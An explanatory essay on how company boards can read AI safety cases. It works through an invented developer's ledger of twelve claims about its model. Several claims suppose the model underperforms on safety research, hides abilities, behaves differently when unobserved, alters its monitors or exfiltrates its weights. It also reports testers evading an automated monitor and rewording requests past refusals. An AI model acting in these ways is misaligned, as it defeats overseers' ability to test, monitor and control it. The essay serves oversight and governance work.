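| Explain | Put the argument in their own words to someone who will question it |
| Predict | Say what would happen to the argument if the system or the evidence changed |
| Challenge | Raise plausible defeaters and notice when the case fits together too neatly |
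| Revise | Say how the case would have to change to support the decision, and whether that is feasible |

In one sample question, which tests prediction, an expert announces that a safeguard is less reliable than claimed, and the decision-maker writes down the consequences before seeing the expert's answer. In another, which tests revision, the decision-maker accepted a risk on the technical team's word, then learns that the team did not properly understand it and has to explain how this affects the decision.

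The statement also lists what the person does not fully understand. For each item, it records how well they understand it and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If so, they must learn it, justify relying on somebody else or decline to decide. Otherwise, they can leave it.

Four people tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. They played experts and decision-makers at the fictional robotics company. They began with a decision to let the whole company use an AI agent. After finding doubts they could not remove, they narrowed the decision to use by the product development team, and finally to whether to pay for the safeguards and evidence that a later deployment decision would need.

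Writing the statements also exposed gaps in the participants' knowledge of a case they had built themselves. One entry in the register records a complete lack of understanding of where the 1 in 10,000 limit in the top claim came from, although the decision depended on it. Another participant worried that a well-built argument can create "the feeling of understanding" before actual understanding.

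The participants designed the tests but did not take them, and nobody has tried the tests on real decision-makers. The trial shows that people can write such statements and learn from them, but it provides no evidence that directors who pass will decide better than those who fail. It also had no comparison group that used an ordinary review.

The full set of tests would also take more time than most part-time directors have. A board could start with one prediction question for each claim that, if false, would reverse its decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that prediction will be a particularly important ability to demonstrate. It is also hard for a director who has read only a summary to fake.

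### When a director may defer to experts

No director can check every test, so the proposal lets directors defer to others. A director who defers must still know what part the test plays in the argument and give reasons for trusting the people who understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues leave open how to justify a long chain of trust, in which a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

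Delaware law sets a fairly low bar. It protects directors who rely in good faith on officers or outside experts, provided they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care. A board that wants to make a good decision should also ask whether the expert examined the evidence personally, because the Nimrod's independent adviser approved reports it had not read. The board should also ask whether the expert would suffer for giving bad news, and whether anybody with nothing to gain has reached the same conclusion.

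Directors cannot settle an unresolved claim by deferring to experts, because the experts do not know the answer either. A researcher may know more than anyone else about scheming and still be unable to say whether a particular model schemes. Directors also cannot leave engineers to decide how much risk to other people is acceptable, because engineers cannot answer that question with technical expertise.

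### Getting dissent to the board unfiltered

Deferring to experts is most dangerous when several opinions have been merged into one before they reach the board. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest checking whether dissenting views in a safety case have been "smoothed away". The officials who approved the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, for example, never heard that engineers had opposed it.

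Reporting the disagreement helps directors only if they can interpret it. In April 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, and the agency's deputy director said about 60%. Teams assigned to argue the skeptical side gave estimates as low as 30% or 40%. According to Friedman, Obama said the debate had given him "not more certainty but more confusion".

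*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) uses this episode to examine how officials express likelihood and confidence. A board that receives conflicting estimates should ask what each one is based on, whether its author was told to be skeptical, and what would change the author's mind. Averaging the estimates is a sensible starting point if everyone has seen the same evidence, but it gives too little weight to what only one person knows.

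To preserve disagreement, assessors should write down their estimates separately before discussing them. Anyone who disputes the status of a claim should be able to write a page explaining why. The board's secretary, not the executive presenting the case, should attach that page unedited, and the executive can reply underneath. If there are too many objections to read, the board can read in full those that would overturn the top claim and receive a list of the rest. Managers should not decide which objections belong in which group. Directors should also meet the staff who tested the model, with no executives present.

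Some channels for staff concerns already exist. Under Anthropic's policy, colleagues' criticism of a Risk Report goes to the board with the report. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers and violations of the act, and to share those staff reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. But a researcher who thinks a claim should be labeled "unresolved" instead of "argued" may have no danger or violation to report, so the company needs a separate route for such objections.

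## A worked board report

Northmere AI, its model Tern 4, and the staff, tests and figures in this example are invented. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also uses a hypothetical developer, and sets out rules that such a company might adopt as policy. This example is the report that the company's directors would read before making a decision.

Northmere's board meets on January 14, 2027. The company wants to sell Tern 4 to the public and to let it write research code overnight with nobody watching. About 300 employees already use the model, but a person has to check each task. The top claim of the safety case is:

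> Over the next six months, public release and unattended internal use of Tern 4 would pose no unacceptable risk from biological misuse, cyber misuse or misaligned behavior in internal use.

The word "unacceptable" needs a definition. Barrett and colleagues suggest a limit on the probability of losing more than a given amount of money or number of lives. In September, before testing began, Northmere's board set its limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It took the casualty and damage thresholds from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

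The top claim leaves out theft of the model by outsiders, which Northmere assesses in a separate report, and dangers that nobody has identified. Any summary of the verdict has to mention both.

### The ledger

Twelve claims support the top claim. All the review dates are in 2027.

| | Claim | Status | Main defeater | Compensating measure | Owner | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **Biological misuse** | | | | | |
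| 1 | Tern 4 gives expert biologists no significant help in designing a new pathogen | Argued | It may have hidden its ability. Refuted: retraining that rewarded correct answers brought out nothing more | Not needed | Head of biosecurity | July 14 |
| 2 | Tern 4 would not help a novice grow a known pathogen | Compensated | Open: a laboratory trial was too small to tell | A filter on questions and answers | Head of safeguards | April 14 |
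| 3 | The biological filter screens every exchange with outside users | Argued | Staff may have missed a route to the model. Refuted: the number of exchanges handled matches the number screened | Not needed | Head of infrastructure | Daily |
| 4 | Customers cannot remove Tern 4's safeguards by retraining it | Argued | An old retraining service might accept Tern 4. Refuted: engineers closed it, and outside testers could not reopen it | Not needed | Head of infrastructure | July 14 |
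| | **Cyber misuse** | | | | | |
| 5 | Tern 4 would not find serious unknown software flaws for criminals | Compensated | Sustained: testers got past its refusals by rewording requests | A separate filter that allows such work only for vetted security teams | Head of safeguards | April 14 |
| 6 | A thief with stolen customer keys could not use Tern 4 on a large scale | Argued | A thief might combine many keys. Refuted: traffic limits stopped a test with 500 keys | Not needed | Head of infrastructure | July 14 |
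| 7 | Northmere can take Tern 4 offline within a day of learning of a new kind of attack | Argued | Executives might delay to protect revenue. Refuted: the duty engineer can act alone, and did so in two unannounced drills | Not needed | Chief risk officer | July 14 |
| 8 | Tern 4 would not help criminals shut down a water or power utility | Unresolved | Open: it broke into 3 of 20 simulated plants, and nobody knows how closely these resemble real ones | None adequate: the cyber filter cannot tell attackers from repair engineers | Head of cyber safety | March 31 |
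| | **Misaligned behavior in internal use** | | | | | |
| 9 | Tern 4 cannot change the systems that monitor it | Argued | It might use an employee's login. Refuted: each change needs physical keys from two people | Not needed | Head of security | July 14 |
| 10 | Tern 4 does its best work on safety research | Compensated | Open: it did worse on some safety tasks, and nobody knows why | Researchers independently repeat every result that a safety decision relies on | Head of research | April 14 |
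| 11 | Tern 4 cannot copy its own weights out of the company | Argued | It might send them in small pieces. Refuted: at the daily limit on outgoing data, this would take 400 days | Not needed | Head of security | July 14 |
| 12 | Tern 4 behaves as well when it thinks nobody is checking as it does in tests | Unresolved | Open: it mentions being tested in 22% of test runs | None adequate: testers got past the automated monitor in 9 of 30 attempts | Head of alignment | June 30 |

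Claim 7 depends on who has the authority to act. Barrett and colleagues suggested an independent authority to oversee shutdown decisions, given the pressure to keep a profitable system online. Northmere gave its duty engineer the power to shut the system down. Its drills cut off paying customers, so they tested whether the company would accept the loss of revenue.

The monitor in the last row is a useful safeguard, but it fails one of the five tests for a compensating measure, because the evidence shows it doesn't work well enough. The biological filter passes all five. It addresses a named doubt, comes from a different family of models than Tern 4, runs on all outside traffic, and has an owner and an end date. Outside testers got past it in 2 of 600 attempts, and neither answer contained a usable method.

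Owners need enough authority to act on their claims. Feakins and colleagues describe how, in established safety practice, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. At Northmere, the heads of department can spend more, but only the chief executive and the board can accept an unresolved claim. The chief risk officer keeps the ledger and does not run research or product development. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice on the most severe risks, recommends this separation.

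### Calculating the shares

Five assessors each divided 100 points of concern among the twelve claims before seeing any test results. Four gave similar weights, which Northmere averaged. The fifth, a safety researcher, disagreed strongly enough that the report lists her weights separately, as the skeptic's.

| Status | Claims | By count | By the assessors' weights | By the skeptic's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
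| Argued | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11 | 7 of 12 = 58% | 12 + 8 + 4 + 3 + 6 + 7 + 5 = 45% | 8 + 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 3 = 30% |
| Compensated | 2, 5, 10 | 3 of 12 = 25% | 18 + 9 + 8 = 35% | 14 + 7 + 9 = 30% |
| Unresolved | 8, 12 | 2 of 12 = 17% | 12 + 8 = 20% | 15 + 25 = 40% |
| Failed | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns are shares of concern about the three named threats, not of the total risk.

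The skeptic's unresolved share is 20 points higher, and claim 12 accounts for 17 of those points. She gives it 25% of her concern, compared with 8% from the other assessors, reasoning that a model that behaves differently under test would undermine much of the other evidence too. She would also change claim 1 to unresolved, because she doubts that retraining would bring out an ability the model was deliberately hiding. That would raise the unresolved share to 32% by the assessors' weights and 48% by her own.

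A director needs to know about this disagreement more than about any of the percentages. If the skeptic is right, a better test of how Tern 4 behaves when unobserved is worth more than any further work on the filters.

### Why the top claim is still unsupported

The top claim depends on all twelve supporting claims. Northmere has not established two of them or limited the harm if they are false, so the top claim is unresolved. It would be unresolved even if those two claims accounted for only 1% of the assessors' concern.

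Even if both claims were settled in Tern 4's favor, the top claim would be "compensated" at best, not "argued", because it would still depend on claims 2, 5 and 10. Northmere could then reasonably release the model, but its directors would be relying on two filters and a team of researchers for as long as customers and staff used it.

Biological misuse is in a better position than the other two threats. Three of its claims are argued and one is compensated, so the claim that its risk is acceptable is compensated. Cyber misuse and misaligned behavior each have an unresolved claim. A board that knows this can look for a way to use Tern 4 that doesn't depend on either unresolved claim.

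### A poor summary

An executive in a hurry could reduce the ledger to one line:

> 83% of safety claims addressed; overall risk low.

The percentage is correct, since seven argued claims and three compensated ones make ten out of twelve. But a director who read only this line would not know that:

- Northmere has not established that its plan is acceptably safe.
- One of the two remaining claims is about whether criminals could use the model to shut down a water or power utility.
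- "Addressed" includes three claims that Northmere has not established, and the protection could disappear if someone changed a setting.
- The unresolved claims make up 17% of the list but 20% to 40% of the assessors' concern.
- Nobody has defined "low", and nobody could defend a figure for the overall risk while claims 8 and 12 are open.
- One assessor in five disagrees with the status of a claim.
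- The assessment leaves out theft by outsiders and dangers that nobody has identified.

The line also doesn't ask the board to do anything. A director would probably note it and move on to the next item.

### The one-page version

Barrett and colleagues suggest giving some readers a "safety-case on a page", and warn that it must stay true to the original argument. Northmere's version could read:

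> **Tern 4 report to the board, January 14, 2027**
> *Evidence up to January 4*
>
> **Verdict.** We have not established that public release and unattended internal use of Tern 4 would be acceptably safe. Two of the twelve claims this depends on are unresolved. We assessed biological misuse, cyber misuse and misaligned behavior in internal use. We did not assess theft of the model by outsiders, and there may be dangers we have not identified.
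>
> **Unresolved claims**
> - We do not know whether criminals could use Tern 4 to shut down a water or power utility. It broke into 3 of 20 simulated plants. We will test it on a full-size copy of a water plant's controls by March 31.
> - We do not know whether Tern 4 behaves well only when it thinks we are watching. No test we know of can settle this. We will compare its behavior in tests with records of its real work by June 30, but that may not be enough.
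>
> **What our compensating measures depend on**
> - The biological filter must run on every exchange with outside users and keep up with new attacks. In tests, 2 of 600 attacks got through.
> - The cyber filter depends on how well we vet the security teams we exempt from it.
> - Our check on Tern 4's safety research requires people to repeat every important result. If they fall behind, we must delay the decisions that rely on those results.
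>
> **Worst credible harm.** If the biological filter failed, Tern 4 might help someone start an epidemic that kills millions. An attack on a utility could leave a city without water and kill hundreds. A misaligned model could corrupt the safety tests of later models, and we cannot put a limit on that harm.
>
> **Shares of concern.** The unresolved claims account for 20% to 40% of our assessors' concern about the three threats, the compensated claims for 30% to 35%, and the argued claims for 30% to 45%.
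>
> **Dissent.** One of our five assessors thinks Tern 4 may have hidden its biological abilities from us. She would allow no outside release yet. Her unedited page is attached.
>
> **Decision requested.** We ask the board to let 200 vetted businesses use Tern 4, and to let staff keep using it only if a person checks each task. Both permissions would end on April 14 unless the board renews them.

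Northmere's assessors found the case "insufficient to make a judgement" because Northmere hasn't shown that Tern 4 is adequately safe or that it is dangerous. Bloomfield gives evaluators this option alongside standard wording for judging a system adequately safe or unsafe.

Bloomfield also wants decision-makers to ask "How wrong can I be?" and "How much does it matter?" The paragraph on the worst credible harm is meant to answer the second question. It mentions the epidemic first, although the claim about novices and pathogens is compensated and a working filter is supposed to prevent that outcome. A director who read only the list of unresolved claims would miss the epidemic, which is the worst outcome in the report.

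Northmere originally planned public release and unattended use. Staff wrote the ledger for that plan, found that they could not support it, and made this narrower request instead.

### The board's options

| Option | What would happen to Tern 4 | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Public release on February 1, and unattended work inside the company | New evidence settles claims 8 and 12 in Tern 4's favor, or Northmere finds a compensating measure for each that passes all five tests |
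| Approve with conditions | 200 vetted businesses use it until April 14, and a person checks each internal task | Little harm is likely in the meantime even if both unresolved claims are false, and Northmere can enforce the limits |
| Restrict use | No customers; 50 researchers use it on computers without internet access | The directors doubt the vetting or the checks on internal work, but isolation would still contain the harm and the research is worth doing |
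| Refuse | No release and no further internal use | Tests show that Tern 4 tries to escape its controls, or the worst harm remains too likely however few people use it |

The January ledger does not justify full approval, and the EU code, which Northmere has signed, would also prevent it. Under the code, a developer that can't judge the risks acceptable has to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, or add safeguards and assess it again. The limited release therefore needs its own written judgment that the risk from giving 200 vetted businesses access is acceptable, not just lower than the risk from the release first proposed.

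Vetting deals fairly well with claim 8, because criminals would have to get past it or break into a customer's account. It does nothing about claim 12, which concerns Northmere's own use of the model. For claim 12, the directors have to decide whether a person who checks each task would notice if Tern 4 misbehaved. Testers acting in the model's place got past the automated monitor in 9 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when a person also checked the work.

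The skeptic objects that Tern 4 writes code faster than the testers and may be better at hiding a fault. The objection is serious, and the directors could reasonably restrict use because of it. Approval with conditions is also defensible if they accept the evidence about human checks and are willing to end the arrangement on time. The next evidence on claim 12 is due in June, two months after the permission ends, so in April they would have to renew the ban on unattended work without that evidence.

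If the board refused only the release, much of the danger would remain because about 300 employees would still be using the model. The board therefore has to vote on internal use as well.

### Events that reopen the report

The status of each claim applies to one version of the model, used in a particular way. The EU code lists several kinds of event that should make a developer update its report, and Northmere has adapted them:

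| Event | Effect on the ledger |
|---|---|
| A safeguard stops running or does worse in a new test | Every claim that relies on it becomes unresolved until the owner shows that it works |
| Engineers retrain Tern 4, connect it to new tools or give it much more computing time per answer | All twelve claims lose their status until staff check which evidence still applies |
| Staff start to use a substantially more capable or riskier model | That model needs its own report, even if nobody plans to sell it |
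| Northmere offers Tern 4 in a new product or to a new group of users | The owners review every claim about who can reach the model |
| A serious incident or near miss involves Tern 4 or a similar model at another company | The owners reopen the claims that the incident puts in doubt |
| Researchers find a better test, or a flaw in an old one | Claims that rest on the old test become unresolved if the flaw could change the result |
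| A review date passes without fresh evidence | A compensated claim becomes unresolved automatically |

The rule about more capable models follows *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. They note that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, so a report written only at release would have come too late.

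Northmere also needs a deadline for telling the directors. Anthropic promises to keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report, or to track and report any noteworthy departure, generally in a later report. That report could be months away, which is too slow for a board that approved a model because a particular filter was running. At Northmere, the owner tells the chief risk officer the same day, and the directors are told within two business days.

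### When a filter is not running

Suppose the board approves the limited release. On February 8, Northmere starts a voice service that lets the public talk to Tern 4 through the telephone lines of Northmere's business customers. The next morning's count shows that the model handled 40,000 more exchanges than the biological filter screened. The engineers who built the voice service had not connected it to the filter.

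Claim 3, that the filter screens every exchange with outside users, has failed. Vetting the 200 businesses does not make up for this, because anyone could call them. Claim 2 counted as compensated only because of the filter, so it is now unresolved. The cyber filter did run on the calls, so claim 5 keeps its status.

| Status | By count | By the assessors' weights | By the skeptic's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
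| Argued | 58% → 50% | 45% → 37% | 30% → 25% |
| Compensated | 25% → 17% | 35% → 17% | 30% → 16% |
| Unresolved | 17% → 25% | 20% → 38% | 40% → 54% |
| Failed | 0% → 8% | 0% → 8% | 0% → 5% |

By the assessors' weights, the unresolved and failed claims together now account for 46% of the concern, up from 20%. In the poor summary, "83% addressed" would become "67% addressed", which sounds like a modest setback. The top claim was unresolved before the discovery and still is, so a director who looked only at the verdict would see no change at all. The report therefore has to begin with the failure:

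> On February 8, our biological filter did not screen 40,000 phone conversations between Tern 4 and members of the public. We have switched off the voice service. We do not yet know whether any caller got dangerous help.

Switching off the service stops the exposure, but Northmere still doesn't know what happened on the calls. Staff have to search all 40,000 conversations and find out why nobody checked the filter before the launch. The claims can return to their old status when that work is finished and a new count shows that the filter covers every route. The directors should also ask whether to continue the limited release until then, because they approved it on the understanding that the filter was running.

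The daily count limited the damage to one day. Without it, the gap could have lasted until the filter's next review in April.

### What the regulator's version adds and leaves out

The EU's AI Office gets the most detail. Besides the reasons for accepting the risk and the conditions under which they would no longer hold, Northmere has to add:

- the results of every relevant test, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each
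- the limits of each safeguard, and the safety margins
- any available reports from the outside evaluators and security reviewers that the code calls for
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead
- its plans for developing the model over the next six months
- in later versions, a list of what has changed and why

Northmere may not remove anything from this version unless national security law requires it. If Northmere sends the full report late, as the code sometimes allows, it must send without delay an interim version that gives its reasons for going ahead. It could not use the extra time to keep quiet about claims 8 and 12.

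The code does not specifically call for reporting internal dissent. Northmere should still attach the skeptic's page, because it identifies a possible weakness in the biological evidence that officials could ask an outside laboratory to check.

California and New York also require information about internal use, which for Northmere is mainly in claims 9 to 12. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says these laws leave developers a lot of discretion over what to include, and offers one format to satisfy both states and the EU. Maheshwari and colleagues would report signs of insider threats to regulators in confidence instead of publishing them. That seems right for how testers got past Northmere's monitor, since a dishonest employee could copy the method.

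Northmere can base its public version on the confidential one, with sensitive passages removed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends this to save work. California allows a developer to redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

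Northmere could therefore withhold the wording of the two attacks that got past the biological filter. It should still publish the number of successful attacks and the status of all twelve claims. Disclosing that claim 12 is unresolved doesn't help an attacker, and without that information readers would misjudge the whole case.

Regulators cannot easily check such a report from the outside. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges this but says developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That may be too optimistic, since Northmere's one-line summary contained an accurate percentage and would still have misled anyone who relied on it. Regulators can protect themselves by asking for details that are hard to fake, such as the daily counts of handled and screened exchanges and the names of any assessors who disagreed.

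Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. If Tern 4 contributed to an attack that seriously and irreversibly disrupted a water utility, Northmere would have two days from learning of the model's involvement to send the AI Office a first report. That report should include the January entry for claim 8, so officials can see what Northmere knew about this danger when it released the model.
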